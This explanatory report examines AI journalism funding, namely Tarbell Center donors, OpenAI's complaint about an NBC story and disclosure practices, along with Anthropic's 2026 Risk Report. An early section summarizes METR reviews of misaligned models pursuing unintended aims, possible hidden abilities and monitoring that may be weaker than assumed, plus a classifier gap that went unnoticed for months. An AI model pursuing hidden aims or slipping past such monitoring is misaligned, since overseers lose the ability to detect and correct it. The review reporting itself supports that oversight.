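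It took three days for Semafor's question about the safeguards to become the main story. The episode also bears on the charge that the safety warnings were marketing. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, traces the six months from a 19,000-word warning essay to the shutdown, and sees a company in an impossible position. Anthropic had spent months explaining how dangerous this kind of model could be without good safeguards, which must have made it easier for officials to act when someone reported a flaw in them. It then lost almost three weeks of sales of its best model, shortly after filing to go public. If the warnings were a sales tactic, they were a risky one. But Anthropic may not have foreseen that risk in April, so the loss is weak evidence of why it issued them.

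### METR's review of the risk report

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that the models it had at the time were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the part on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehavior it knows about would do little harm, and that severe problems it doesn't know about are very unlikely. It adds that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

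According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological requests. Launch-day reporters could not have known about the gap, but it is a good reason not to take a company's word about its classifiers.

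In a review METR published on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They thought the models were safe mainly because their abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

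Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The review was critical, so its publication without cuts is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to protect its image.

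METR had much more access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was holding back details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Doing so could serve safety, if faster AI development is dangerous, and also Anthropic's commercial interests, if those developers are its competitors. A reporter who has only the published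 version can't tell how much each reason counted.

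## Does it matter who paid for the reporting?

In late 2025, after NBC News published its October story about the subpoenas, OpenAI complained privately to the network that the Tarbell Center had paid the author, very likely Perlo. Its representatives pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was also a Tarbell donor. Tani reported that OpenAI was frustrated "not with the reporting, but with who paid for it," and that NBC then "quietly appended" a disclosure.

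In November the Washington Examiner published its review of articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows. The review mentions NBC's disclosure, so NBC had added it within weeks of the story, but it doesn't mention OpenAI's complaint. Tani made the complaint public on 7 December. He wrote that the Examiner's piece had "popped up" around the time he began asking about Tarbell, but he offered no evidence that OpenAI was involved in the piece. He grouped it with other attacks on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe.

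OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said it was "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". He was right that OpenAI had not addressed the findings, but a conflict of interest can matter even when a story is accurate, and NBC evidently thought this one was worth disclosing to readers.

Semafor, Tani's employer, took on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this but didn't explain why the agreement ended.

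### Where the money came from

The Future of Life Institute provided very little of Tarbell's funding. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in grants to the center between 2022 and late 2026. Only one grant, for $150,000, or about 0.6% of the total, came from the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave $23.1 million, or 89%. It manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

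The Future of Life Institute's own record of that grant, *Tarbell* (2025), says it supported Tarbell Grants, which pays established journalists for individual projects and is separate from the fellowships. According to the Washington Examiner, Tarbell reports receiving between $100,000 and $1 million from the institute, and $150,000 fits that range. civictech.guide's directory entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists the institute as a donor only for 2024. The institute published its record in February 2025, so these are probably all the same grant. There is no sign of a second one for fellowships.

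OpenAI was right that the institute funded Tarbell, but any link between that funding and the reporter's salary was indirect. Tarbell planned to hand out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, and the institute's gift would have covered more than 40% of that. If Tarbell would otherwise have funded those grants from elsewhere in its budget, the gift left more money for everything else, including fellows, but it would not have freed any money if Tarbell would otherwise have made fewer grants.

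Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, has also given Tarbell $2.1 million. More than a third of that came in September 2026, long after the NBC story, but the rest is still several times what the institute gave.

The percentages would have been different in October 2025. Fox News put Coefficient Giving's total at just over $4.7 million, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by the financial blog ZeroHedge. Either Fox missed some grants or most of the $23.1 million came later. If the lower figure is a fair guide to 2025, the institute's share was still small then, at about 2%.

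Critics have since turned to a different donor interest, Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. That tie is the focus of *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), for Fox News, and *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), for the Washington Examiner. It is arguably the more serious conflict for the subpoena story, since Tarbell's biggest donor had ties to a company that could benefit from bad news about OpenAI. According to the Examiner, NBC's disclosure covered only the Future of Life Institute.

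Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, told Tani that the foundation has "no involvement in coverage decisions". She is a former executive editor of *Time*, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows, but she was speaking for the donor. Tani says Tarbell fellows have written stories critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Those stories are evidence against a simple scheme to help Anthropic, though he doesn't say how many there were.

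### Were the facts right?

The main facts of the subpoena story appear to be right. OpenAI's chief strategy officer publicly defended the subpoenas, which he probably wouldn't have done if the company hadn't sent them. The Verge also reported that there were at least seven recipients. Fortune (2025) had already covered Encode's subpoena on 10 October. It reported that the group had refused to hand over any documents, on the grounds that Musk didn't fund it. Encode said it had heard nothing since.

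These outlets interviewed some of the same people, so their stories are not completely independent checks. But a subpoena is a document that a reporter can ask to see, and nothing in Tani's account suggests that OpenAI asked NBC for a correction.

Marius Hobbhahn's praise for the accuracy of Tarbell fellows is weaker evidence. He said he wasn't praising them for sharing his opinions, and that their questions were often critical. He would notice mistakes about his own research, but his praise is less useful for judging how a fellow would handle a legal dispute, and he didn't mention NBC.

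He was also recommending a donation to Tarbell that the center later returned. In September 2026 it gave back all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty in the fraud case over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tarbell will evidently refuse money that might embarrass it, at least when the sum is small, as this one was at about 0.1% of what it has received.

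### Does the money affect which stories get written?

Crosson says Tarbell has two editorial firewalls, one between donors and the center's work and another between the center and the newsrooms it supports (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Together with the host editors' control over assignments, these should prevent a donor from ordering or killing a story, but a funder can still affect coverage without giving orders.

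The Washington Examiner tried to show such an effect by reading what the 2025 fellows had published, and found that AI safety and regulation were "among the topics that appeared most frequently". It gave no counts and made no comparison with other AI reporters, so readers can't tell whether the fellows covered these subjects more than their colleagues did. Safety and regulation were among the biggest AI stories of 2025, so almost any AI reporter would probably have covered them often.

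The article's examples are also weak evidence that funding shaped the coverage. Deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and the energy used by data centers worry many people who have no interest in effective altruism. The article also notes that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give every reporter a reason to write critical stories, whoever paid their salary. A fair test would compare fellows with staff reporters covering AI at the same outlets over the same months, and count the stories on each subject.

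The Examiner's point about NBC's layoffs is better. Without outside money, the network might have had nobody in that job. Tarbell's donors can therefore increase AI coverage even if each article is what an ordinary reporter would have written.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, argues that Tarbell "has already exercised its influence" by choosing the fellows. An editor can then leave a reporter completely free and still get the stories that reporter is inclined to write. The order of selection fits Downes's argument. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, newsrooms will still interview applicants for the 2027 intake only after Tarbell has. Newsrooms can turn a candidate down, but they don't see the people Tarbell has already rejected.

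Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". That is hard to reconcile with its call for 2025 fellows, which favored people concerned about AI's risks. A good reporter who thought those risks were mostly hype might reasonably have decided not to apply. Tarbell dropped that wording from the next year's call, so the objection is weaker for later classes.

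If Perlo was the fellow, he fits Downes's argument well, since he had already argued in print that companies would resist government oversight. Nothing suggests that Tarbell gave him that view, but Tarbell may have helped someone who already held it get a job at a national network. Every employer chooses its reporters, but it is unusual for an outside group with a view of the subject to make the first selection.

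Downes is less careful about Tarbell's funding. He says the Future of Life Institute funds Tarbell but doesn't mention that far larger sums come from other sources.

Fellows may also have reason to please the center. A fellow who hopes Tarbell will fund an extra year might avoid a story that would annoy the people paying for it, even if nobody asks them to. There is no evidence that this has happened. Fellows also have to impress the host's editors, who can offer them a permanent job, and that probably matters more to most of them.

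The best evidence that the Tarbell Center's money affects story selection is its own fundraising appeal, in which it asks donors to pay for more coverage of particular subjects. The center argues that without outside help newsrooms will "likely fail to cover AI with the urgency required". It blames thin budgets and journalists' skepticism that advanced AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society. It wants every major newsroom to have a dedicated team that understands such risks, and it aims to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

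The Future of Life Institute paid for a more direct program. Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* offers journalists between $1,000 and $15,000 for work on harms from advanced models, the inner workings of leading AI companies and lobbying over AI policy. The institute's grant record describes the program in nearly the same terms. The institute seems to have backed a plan it liked, so it would have little need to interfere afterwards.

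The funding probably didn't determine whether NBC covered the subpoenas, since several other outlets covered them and NBC wasn't the first. The network would have had good reason to run a story even with no fellow, but it might have been shorter or come out later without a specialist to call around and find out how many groups OpenAI had subpoenaed.

Tarbell can now have much more effect. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes it as a nonprofit "close to the AI safety movement". It plans to spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. Its grants over the previous four years came to about $400,000, according to Abu-Fadel. Most new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. The first two are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose made in partnership with NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR team that covers power and influence. Newton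 had worked with Tarbell before through his newsletter, Platformer, and Roose said Tarbell hadn't interfered.

Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the fund's priorities include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies and investigations of lobbying. They also include AI's transformative potential, its effect on jobs and developments in China, so the list isn't only about harm. Recipients make all editorial decisions. Still, a newsroom that has hired a team with a large grant will want the grant renewed, and it knows from the start which subjects the funder prefers.

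### Were readers told in time?

NBC added its disclosure only after OpenAI complained, so the story's first readers weren't told that a group in the article had given money to the organization paying its author. The conflict involved little money, but it was easy to spot, and a sentence at the bottom of the article would have dealt with it. The delay gave OpenAI a fair complaint about a story whose facts the company hadn't challenged.

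NBC was responsible for what it told its readers, though Tarbell could have warned the network about the overlap. Abu-Fadel reported in October 2026 that Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. It isn't clear whether Tarbell was already asking for that a year earlier. A request is also a fairly weak rule because newsrooms can ignore it. In August 2026, eight months after the NBC dispute became widely known, Briceno reported that *Time* and The Verge were not telling readers that Tarbell funded some of their AI reporters.

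The same question came up at The New York Times in November 2026, mainly about another funder, Omidyar Network. On the day Anthropic set the price for its stock market listing, the paper ran an essay by its new contributing writer Jasmine Sun about what the company's employees believe. Earlier that year, Sun had received $50,000 from a residency run by Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The essay didn't mention this, according to 凤凰网. Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial independence.

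ZeroHedge also raised Sun's past support from Tarbell. Crosson replied that the center had paid only for an August story about data centers, which had disclosed the funding. If so, Tarbell's funding was handled properly, and NBC could have done the same from the start. A reporter's later work is a harder case, because the money for one article can still matter to readers of the next, especially when the reporter might apply for more.

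Tani doubts that disclosure is enough. He thinks fellows have produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", but warns that with trust in the media so low, editors "may want to think twice" about reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His argument applies even if no story is slanted. A reader who already distrusts NBC may take the disclosure as proof of bias, and a company that dislikes an article can talk about the funding instead of the facts, as OpenAI did. But if NBC had turned the money down, it might have had no specialist on the story, and readers would have lost out too.

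OpenAI is in a poor position to object to outside money in newsrooms, though its complaint about NBC may still be right. It has committed another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a local news fellowship program run by the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Newsrooms can now take money from an AI company or from donors who worry about AI companies, and readers need to know about either one. A neutral judge may be hard to find. When Tani asked a leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media about the Tarbell arrangement, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.
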